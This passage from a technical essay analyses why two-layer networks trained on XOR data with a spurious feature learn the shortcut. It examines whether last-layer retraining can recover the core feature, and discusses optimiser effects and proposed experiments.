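The proof gives some theoretical support to Just Train Twice. In this model, an early network's mistakes match the minority examples once this phase is over, but stopping training sooner would give a poor match. The spurious weight also grows more slowly when ε is larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest this is one way discarding majority examples could help. The effect is small unless the balance changes a lot, since raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers ½ − ε only from 0.45 to 0.40.

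Much of the proof deals with the d − 3 remaining weights. Each is tiny, but together they make up most of the weight vector at the start, and the proof would fail if they grew. With normally distributed inputs, the average update to these weights would point exactly along their existing values, which would make their growth easy to track. With ±1 inputs this is only approximately true, so the proof has to bound the error and show that no single weight becomes large. LaBonte and Muthukumar disclose that they used language models to help derive several of these approximation results and that they checked all the proofs themselves.

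### Equal and opposite margins

The approximation that every example has the same gradient weight soon fails because the network grows too large. In Glasgow's proof it lasts for about log(d)/η steps, but here the spurious weight breaks it after about log log(d)/η steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar track the margins instead for the rest of training.

By this point x₃ decides, on nearly every input, which neurons are on. The score is therefore close to γ·x₃, where γ is an average of the squared spurious weights. Majority examples have a margin of about γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ. With σ for the sigmoid function, the majority pushes the spurious weight up in proportion to (1 − ε)·(1 − σ(γ)), and the minority pushes it down in proportion to ε·σ(γ). The difference simplifies, and the change per step is about

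η·w₃·(1 − ε − σ(γ)).

While γ is small, σ(γ) is about ½ and growth stays exponential. Once γ is large, 1 − σ(γ) is close to e^(−γ), so growth slows sharply. The proof follows γ until it reaches log log d, and this phase takes up most of the training period.

Meanwhile, the core weight changes per step by at most about

η·e^(−γ)·(largest w₃²)·(core weight) + η·θ/(log(d)·√d).

Two things hold back the core feature. The majority examples have little weight in the gradient, as in gradient starvation, and the neurons no longer respond to x₁ and x₂. Two examples that differ only in the signs of x₁ and x₂ have the same x₃, so a neuron is either on for both or off for both, and their gradients for its weights on x₁ and x₂ cancel.

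The formula for the early gradient shows how strong the second effect is. The push on the core weight is proportional to the probability that

|w₃ + (sum from the remaining inputs)| ≤ √2·(core weight).

The sum from the remaining inputs behaves roughly like a normal variable with mean zero. If w₃ is five standard deviations from zero, this probability is about e^12.5 (270,000) times smaller than it would be with w₃ = 0. Here the proof shows that the spurious weight is much larger than everything else in the neuron, a stronger condition that Qiu and colleagues' lemma about spurious neurons lacked.

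Over this whole phase, the core weight grows by at most a power of log d, but it would need to grow by about √d to compete.

### Where the proof breaks down

The spurious weight stops growing when σ(γ) = 1 − ε, or γ = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is the best margin for a network that uses only the spurious feature. The proof requires the weight to still be growing when γ = log log d. At that point e^(−γ) = 1/log d, so ε must be smaller than 1/log d. The proof uses the condition on ε only here.

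If ε is constant, γ reaches its ceiling while the minority examples still have substantial weight in the gradient. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with a ten-neuron network, using d = 100, θ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. The core weights stayed suppressed when ε was small, but several neurons developed large core weights at around step 500 when ε was large enough.

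Neurons with large core weights had small spurious weights, and vice versa. So the network had split into a core subnetwork and a spurious subnetwork, and the core subnetwork was bigger when ε was larger. The spurious weights never disappeared. In runs with 50 neurons, the average margins of the majority and minority groups were equal and opposite at small ε. At larger ε, the minority margin eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly.

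These runs are far outside the conditions of the theorem. At d = 100 and θ = 0.01, the batch size is 5,000, while d·log⁶(d)/θ² is about 9.5 billion, and the network has ten neurons, while log⁵ d is about 2,100. Conditions of this kind do not set exact limits at a particular d. The early phases still look much the same in the simulations as in the proof, which suggests that the behaviour occurs more generally than the theorem shows.

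It is less clear why some neurons switch to the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the spurious weight overshoots its ceiling and then shrinks, which weakens the suppression and lets the core feature grow. But their recurrence does not overshoot at a learning rate of 0.05. The growth factor falls smoothly to zero at the ceiling, and they prove that an idealised spurious weight approaches the ceiling from one side. The spurious weights in the simulation did rise and then fall, so something else must have pushed them down. The growing core weights may have done so, because the spurious feature reduces the loss less once the network has learned some of the core feature. But that would not explain how the core weights began to grow.

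### An idealised neuron

To estimate when the core feature overtakes the spurious one, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduced the problem to a single neuron with a core weight c, a spurious weight s and an output weight equal to s. Its margin is s·(c + s) on the majority and s·(c − s) on the minority. The neuron starts to get minority examples right when c overtakes s, because the minority margin then turns positive.

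Suppose s has already reached its equilibrium, where s² = log((1 − ε)/ε), and c is still tiny. Each group then contributes a gradient weight of ε(1 − ε). In the idealised equations, c grows at a rate equal to s² times the total gradient weight,

R = 2ε(1 − ε)·log((1 − ε)/ε).

Without the effect of c on the margins, the crossing happens at time log(s/c₀)/R, where c₀ is the initial core weight. That effect changes the crossing time by an amount that does not depend on c₀.

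For ε = 0.1 and c₀ = 0.001, the value of θ/√d in the simulations, s = √2.197 = 1.48 and R = 0.18 × 2.197 = 0.395. The crossing time is therefore log(1,482)/0.395 = 7.30/0.395, or about 18. Lowering ε to 0.01 gives s = 2.14 and R = 0.091, which raises the crossing time to 7.67/0.091, or about 84.

| ε | Growth rate R | Crossing time | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.099 | 61 | 1,230 |
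| 0.2 | 0.444 | 16 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 0.395 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 27 | 530 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,690 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 571 | 11,400 |

The spurious weight also takes time to reach its equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, it takes about 12 more time units to grow from 0.01 to 1.48 at a rate of 0.4, so the crossing would come roughly 600 steps into training. The core neurons in the simulations appeared after a similar number of steps.

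The formula also suggests that a constant ε only delays the core feature. Since c₀ is about θ/√d, the crossing time grows in proportion to log d when θ is fixed or shrinks no faster than a power of d. Learning XOR alone also takes time of order log d. When ε shrinks faster than 1/log d, R goes to zero and the crossing comes long after the period the theorem covers. If neurons in the theorem's setting behave like the idealised one, the core feature may eventually overtake the spurious one there too.

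There is good reason to doubt the guide, though, because the top row of the table is implausible for a real network. At ε = 0.45 the spurious feature is almost useless and should hardly interfere, but under the formula the core feature takes over more slowly than at ε = 0.05. The cause is the assumption that the output weight equals the spurious weight. When the spurious feature is weak, this makes the output weight small, so the core weight barely grows. In a real network the output weight is close to the length of the whole weight vector, so it would not shrink like this.

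The growth equation is also questionable. The proof gives an upper limit on how fast the core weight can grow, and the idealised neuron's core weight grows at roughly that limit. But when a neuron's spurious weight dominates, x₃ determines whether the neuron is active, so the gradient contributions from paired examples nearly cancel for its core weight. Larger gradient weights on the minority do not change this, because both examples in a pair belong to the same group. In the simulations, the core feature appeared in neurons with small spurious weights, rather than overtaking the spurious feature inside a single neuron, as the formula describes. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open the analysis of a full network at constant ε and suggest studying the limit of infinitely many neurons.

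### Batch size and the type of data

The theorem requires batches so large that every step nearly follows the average gradient, which may make the spurious feature look more dominant than it would be in practice. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* proves for linear models that SGD reduces reliance on spurious features, and that the effect is stronger with smaller batches and larger learning rates. It reports the same effect in deep networks. Gradient descent on the full dataset did not reduce the reliance and sometimes seemed to increase it.

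The restriction to ±1 inputs also matters. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) studies XOR with normally distributed inputs, where many examples lie very close to the class boundary. It notes that Glasgow's proof depends on a gap between the classes, which such data lack. LaBonte and Muthukumar's results are also limited to ±1 inputs, as well as to two-layer networks and data with one core and one spurious feature.

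### Does this justify last-layer retraining?

LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that the separate subnetworks justify the assumption behind Deep Feature Reweighting, and that the method works by finding the core subnetwork and giving it more weight. They also present their results as support for the four findings of Qiu and colleagues, but their evidence for two of these, the separate subnetworks and the persistence of the spurious feature, comes only from simulations.

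As in the parity experiments, separate subnetworks would make it plausible that retraining the last layer helps. But the evidence for them here is a plot of a few neurons' weights, and the simulations track weights and margins without fitting a new last layer. The separation was also clearest at the larger values of ε, where the network eventually classified both groups correctly without retraining. Retraining could therefore help only between the time the core neurons start to grow and the time the minority margin turns positive.

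The theorem covers the network's own predictions, not accuracy after retraining. However, the structure the proof establishes is enough to derive a limit, which goes against the feature-learning assumption.

At the end of the period that the theorem covers, x₃ decides which neurons are on for nearly every input. For a fixed value of x₃, each neuron therefore outputs either zero or a plain weighted sum of the inputs. Whatever its weights, a new last layer then gives a score of the form

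k + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂,

where k depends on x₃ and the remaining inputs. The scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to 2k, and so do the scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). To classify all four correctly, the first two scores would have to be positive and the last two negative, which is impossible if their sums are equal. The new last layer must get at least one of the four wrong. This limits its worst-group accuracy to about 75%, no matter how much group-balanced data someone uses to fit it.

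The core feature is therefore not linearly decodable in the theorem's setting. In a very wide network it may have been decodable before training, because a linear classifier can compute XOR from enough random neurons. Training would then have removed the feature, much as Hermann and Lampinen saw some features become harder to decode in their experiments.

This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' results on MNIST-CIFAR, where decoding largely failed at ε = 0 but not at 0.01 or 0.05. The two settings with some minority examples, 0.01 and 0.05, are closer to a constant ε. For constant ε, the evidence from the XOR model is limited to the simulations and the idealised neuron.

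## What a proof of the feature-learning assumption would have to show

No new last layer can recover the core feature in the XOR theorem's setting, where ε shrinks to zero. A theorem supporting last-layer retraining would therefore have to keep ε constant. Its outline would be as follows.

*Take data with d inputs, a core feature, a spurious feature and a constant minority share ε. Train a network of a stated design by ERM for T steps, with a stated optimiser. Freeze the representation and fit a linear classifier to n group-balanced examples. With high probability, this classifier has a worst-group accuracy of at least 1 − δ.*

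The statement alone could hold for reasons unrelated to ERM. The proof must also show that the same fit fails on the initial weights, since enough random neurons can already make XOR decodable, and n must be too small to train a whole new network. The theorem must also cover a period of training when the network still misclassifies many minority examples, because otherwise there are no errors for a new last layer to correct.

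### Many neurons at a constant ε

LaBonte and Muthukumar's result for constant ε covers a single idealised neuron. A real proof has to follow many neurons, which influence one another only through the network's score. The score is an average over neurons, so it depends only on what share of them has each combination of weights. If each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its weights, the network is a cloud of points. As the number of neurons grows, the network approaches its mean-field limit, in which the random starting cloud becomes a smooth density and training moves that density deterministically.

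The density's motion is called a Wasserstein gradient flow. Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given distance. For a density, the distance is how far the points have to travel to turn one cloud into another. In steepest descent under this distance, every point follows its own gradient, while the score depends on the whole cloud.

LaBonte and Muthukumar expect their idealised result to extend to this limit, and propose deriving equations for the distribution of core and spurious weights. The approach is attractive because the irrelevant inputs in the XOR model are interchangeable, so a neuron with d input weights reduces, at least approximately, to five numbers: its core, opposing and spurious weights, the norm of its remaining input weights, and its output weight.

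The result would still have to apply to networks of finite size. According to Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, the usual bounds on the gap between a finite network and its infinite-width limit grow like e^T, where T is the training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). If T is log d, e^T is only d, and a somewhat wider network can compensate. If T is √d, the factor is about 22,000 at d = 100 and about 10⁴³ at d = 10,000, so the bound is useless. Glasgow's earlier XOR proof avoided the mean-field method because, applied directly, it breaks down after a constant amount of time, and the network needs longer than that to leave its starting point.

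Glasgow and colleagues proved that under certain conditions a width polynomial in d and T is enough. One condition is that the loss curves upwards around each neuron of the ideal solution, so that training moves any nearby neuron towards it. Another is that a small shift in one neuron has little effect on the others, on average at most of order 1/T. They verified the conditions for a target that depends on a single direction in the input, where training time is a power of d. They do not believe all the conditions are necessary.

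This theory would be hard to apply to XOR with a shortcut for several reasons. The paper keeps every neuron at a fixed length, but Glasgow's XOR proof relies on neurons that have learned the core feature growing larger than the rest. The paper also assumes a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. The stability condition may be the hardest to meet, because a tiny perturbation could move a neuron on the border between the core and spurious groups into either one.

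Even at constant ε, the spurious weight dominates in every neuron after early training, so some neurons must leave the spurious group before a core subnetwork can exist. If x₃ alone decided which neurons were on, the gradients on the core weights would cancel completely. Once the spurious margin reached its best value, the network would be at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although a lower loss is possible. In practice, the other inputs sometimes override x₃, so the network can escape, but for large d this could take much longer than the idealised neuron suggests. The mean-field bounds are also weakest for large d.

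Last-layer retraining does not need fully separate subnetworks. For example, the table shows the sum of the outputs of two neurons whose weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ are (1, −1, c) and (−1, 1, c), where c is between 0 and 2.

| | Label +1 | Label −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = +1 | 2 + c | 2c |
| x₃ = −1 | 2 − c | 0 |

If other neurons carry x₃, the last layer can set a separate threshold for each row, and the gap between the labels is 2 − c in both. The core feature is therefore decodable from neurons that mix it with the spurious one, as long as the spurious weight is smaller than the two core weights together. At c = 2 the gap closes, and above that the two columns are identical. So it might be enough to prove that a lasting share of neurons stays on the right side of this line, which is a much weaker claim than disjointness. (The calculation leaves out the remaining inputs, which would blur the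 gap.)

Infinitely wide networks also have stronger guarantees, but these do not answer the question. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that a noisy form of gradient descent with a weight penalty takes an infinitely wide two-layer network to the lowest possible loss in a polynomial number of steps. A network at that endpoint would probably classify the minority correctly without retraining, so the theorem about retraining has to describe the network before it gets there.

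### From weights to a small balanced set

Even with a complete description of the neurons, we would not know how many balanced examples the new last layer needs. Group-balanced data in the XOR model are the same as ordinary XOR data without a spurious feature, so known results for XOR give two points of comparison.

The first baseline is a method with fixed features, such as a linear classifier on random neurons or a network so wide that it behaves like one. Wei and colleagues studied XOR rotated by 45 degrees, where the label is +1 when the first two inputs are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and −1 when they are (0, 1) or (0, −1). The other d − 2 inputs are random signs. They proved that a fixed-feature method based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network whose features hardly change during training, still misclassifies a constant share of inputs with up to about d² training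 examples. The best two-layer network with a weak weight penalty has an error of at most about √(d/n) with n examples, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

The kernel treats all inputs alike, so it cannot concentrate on the informative ones, x₁ and x₂. Their product is one of d(d − 1)/2 possible products of two different inputs, or one of 4,950 when d = 100. With fewer examples than products, the kernel method can fit the labels by spreading small weights over many irrelevant products. A network that learns features can instead concentrate its neurons' weights on x₁ and x₂.

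The second benchmark is the roughly d examples that SGD needs, and Glasgow notes that no method that treats all directions alike can do much better. If a new last layer succeeds with n far below d², fixed random features cannot explain its success. If it succeeds with n far below d, no method of that kind could have learned XOR from the balanced set alone, so the network must have learned it during ERM.

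Separate subnetworks would meet even the stricter test. Let R be the length of the longest representation vector, and let γ be the smallest margin with the best last-layer weights of length 1. The classical analysis of the perceptron, an early method for fitting linear classifiers, gives an expected error of at most (R/γ)²/n after n examples. With four equal groups, the worst group's error is at most four times the average, so n = 4(R/γ)²/δ examples are enough to bring its expected error down to δ.

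Suppose a share q of the neurons computes the core feature, divided equally among the four kinds needed for XOR, and the rest respond only to x₃. If every neuron outputs 1 when it is on, then (R/γ)² = 4 + 8(1 − q)/q.

| Share of core neurons | (R/γ)² | Balanced examples for 90% worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 480 |
| 10% | 76 | 3,040 |
| 1% | 796 | 31,840 |

These numbers are upper limits and do not depend on d. A penalty that favours a few large weights might do better. But trained neurons also keep small weights on all the irrelevant inputs, and a proof would have to show that the combined effect of these weights stays small compared with the core signal.

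### Overlapping features, wrong labels and several shortcuts

In the XOR model, the core and spurious features occupy different inputs, every label is correct, and there is one shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that their analysis also holds after a rotation that mixes the features across all the inputs, so the features need not occupy separate inputs. The analysis does require the feature directions to be at right angles. If the spurious direction overlapped with x₁, flipping x₁ and x₂ would also change the spurious feature, and the pairs of examples that cancel in the proof would no longer cancel.

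When some labels are wrong, the outcome depends on whether the spurious feature tracks the recorded label or the true one. Suppose that 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, while the core feature always gives the true label. If the spurious feature matches the recorded label 95% of the time, independently of which labels are wrong, the score with the lowest loss is 2.20 times the core feature plus 2.94 times the spurious one. The network should then follow the spurious feature whenever the two features disagree, however long it trains. If the spurious feature instead matches the true label 95% of the time, the best score is 2.20 times the core feature alone. A guarantee for last-layer retraining would be most valuable in the first case, because more training would never fix the network's own predictions.

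Several shortcuts together can weaken the push towards the core feature far more than one does. If a network makes the best use of independent shortcuts that are each right 95% of the time, the push falls to 19% of its original strength with one shortcut, 10% with two and 3% with three. Three such shortcuts weaken the push about as much as a single shortcut with ε = 0.007. A theorem stated in terms of one ε could therefore be badly misleading for photographs, where lighting, background and camera may all correlate with the label.

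### The theorem has to name the optimiser

ERM specifies what training should minimise, but not how. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks from random weights until they classified every training example correctly, varying only the learning rate. They then tested the networks on data in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label, and accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy.

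| Data | Network | ε | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% to 85.7% |
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 0.025 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% to 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 0.025 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
| Two digits side by side | ResNet-50 | 0.025 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% to 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR with ten classes | ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% |

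Two networks of the same design can thus fit the same training set of paired digits perfectly and still differ by more than 50 points. The effect was small for the fully connected network on coloured digits, so it also depends on the design.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Large steps make the scores grow quickly while the network still predicts from the spurious feature. At ε = 0.025, minority examples account for 10% of the loss when the margins are 1 on the majority and −1 on the minority, 62% when they are ±3, and 98% when they are ±6. For a network that uses only the spurious feature, the loss is lowest at margins of ±3.7. With very small steps, the margins approach these values and stop, but a large step can overshoot them, and the minority examples then push the spurious weights down sharply.

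This calculation suggests that overshooting helps by dismantling spurious neurons. It does not strengthen the push towards the core feature, because the total gradient weight at a margin of 6 is about half its value at 3.7. Consistent with this, at a high learning rate, almost all neurons that responded mainly to the class continued to do so after about the tenth step, while neurons that responded mainly to the spurious feature often changed. Qiu and colleagues had seen spurious neurons persist, so the stability of the subnetworks may depend on the learning rate. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires a learning rate that shrinks as d grows, which rules out such overshooting.

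The choice of update rule also matters. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its directions have the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares it with gradient descent in two-layer linear networks that start from tiny weights. Gradient descent learns components one after another, taking time proportional to 1/s for a component of strength s. A simplified Muon learns all components at the same rate and finishes each in time proportional to √s. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long because there is less to learn.

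They also trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position gave away the label. The digit and the pixel both always matched the label, so ε was 0. When they moved the pixel to another digit's position at test time, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network the pixel. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached higher peak accuracy if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon did if it had been bright. This is a reason to doubt that a less simplicity-biased optimiser would generally protect the core feature.

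A theorem about ERM in general may therefore be false, and one about SGD may not hold for Muon. But these experiments do not refute the feature-learning assumption, because both groups tested which feature the networks used and neither fitted a new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that networks with very different accuracies on Waterbirds could come within a few points of each other after last-layer retraining. Barsbey and colleagues found that neurons in the representation became more selective for the core feature at higher learning rates, but a linear classifier could recover that feature by combining many weakly selective neurons.

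### Depth and pretraining

A proof for the pretrained deep networks behind most of the benchmark evidence may sometimes need to show only that ERM does not destroy the core feature. Suppose some last-layer weights with norm 1 classify every image correctly from the pretrained representation, with a margin of at least γ₀. If training moves each image's representation by less than γ₀, the same weights still classify every image correctly, because no score can change by more than the distance its representation moves.

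This argument might cover light fine-tuning on Waterbirds but not BERT on MultiNLI, where ERM itself made the core feature decodable. A theorem for such cases would have to specify what pretraining supplied and show how training builds the core feature from it through many layers. Theory for transformers is far from this. Dragutinović and colleagues found that gradient descent trains attention heads one by one and simplified Muon trains them together, but they analysed only one layer of simplified attention on a regression task with no spurious feature.

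Pretraining might also make the optimiser less important. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CelebA with learning rates that differed by a factor of a thousand, and worst-group accuracy varied only between 40.9% and 48.2%, a much smaller range than on most of their artificial datasets. The data, network and optimiser also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

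### Predictions that experiments could refute

If the core feature is merely delayed, there should be a threshold in ε for any fixed training time, and it should move with the gap in complexity. Let T_core and T_spur be the number of steps that the network needs to learn each feature alone. Roughly, the push towards the core feature has its full strength until the network learns the spurious one, and 4ε(1 − ε) of that strength afterwards. The network then learns the core feature within T steps if

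4ε(1 − ε) > (T_core − T_spur)/(T − T_spur).

For T = 20,000 and T_core = 4,000, this gives the following thresholds.

| Steps to learn the spurious feature alone | Smallest ε at which the core feature appears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 |
| 3,000 | 0.015 |

Experiments with parities of different degrees could test the account directly. Each training step would use new examples to prevent memorisation, and a newly fitted last layer would measure decodability. The account would be wrong if the threshold did not change as the spurious parity became harder. If the threshold changed as predicted but was always much higher than predicted, the likely cause would be the spurious feature's control over which neurons are on, which the formula ignores.

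The XOR model allows a sharper test of that control. At ε = 0.1, with the starting scale used in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the idealised neuron's crossing time rises only from about 18 to about 24 time units when d goes from 100 to 10,000. If the crossing time rose much more steeply in full networks, that would refute the idealised account and suggest that full networks get stuck near a saddle point.

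The subnetwork account predicts that the number of balanced examples needed to fit a new last layer hardly changes with d. An experimenter could test this by doubling d repeatedly and comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same width. If the trained network's requirement quadrupled each time, as expected with fixed features, ERM would have contributed little. The account also predicts that deleting the supposed core neurons before fitting the last layer would bring accuracy close to chance. If it did not, the core feature would be spread through the network, and last-layer retraining would need another explanation.

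The simplest and most useful missing experiment on the optimiser would be to freeze Barsbey and colleagues' networks from the lowest and highest learning rates and fit new last layers to the same balanced data. If the 50-point gap on paired digits nearly vanished, the learning rate would mainly affect how the last layer uses the features. If most of the gap remained, the claim that ERM makes the core feature decodable at any learning rate would be false for that task.

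Training with Muon would test why networks learn the core feature late. If the delay comes from the small size of the core gradient, a small ε should slow Muon much less than SGD, because Muon discards the gradient's size, at least with batches large enough to keep noise low. At ε = 0.01, SGD should take about 25 times as long to learn the core feature as it would without the correlation. A similar slowdown under Muon would count against gradient size as the explanation.
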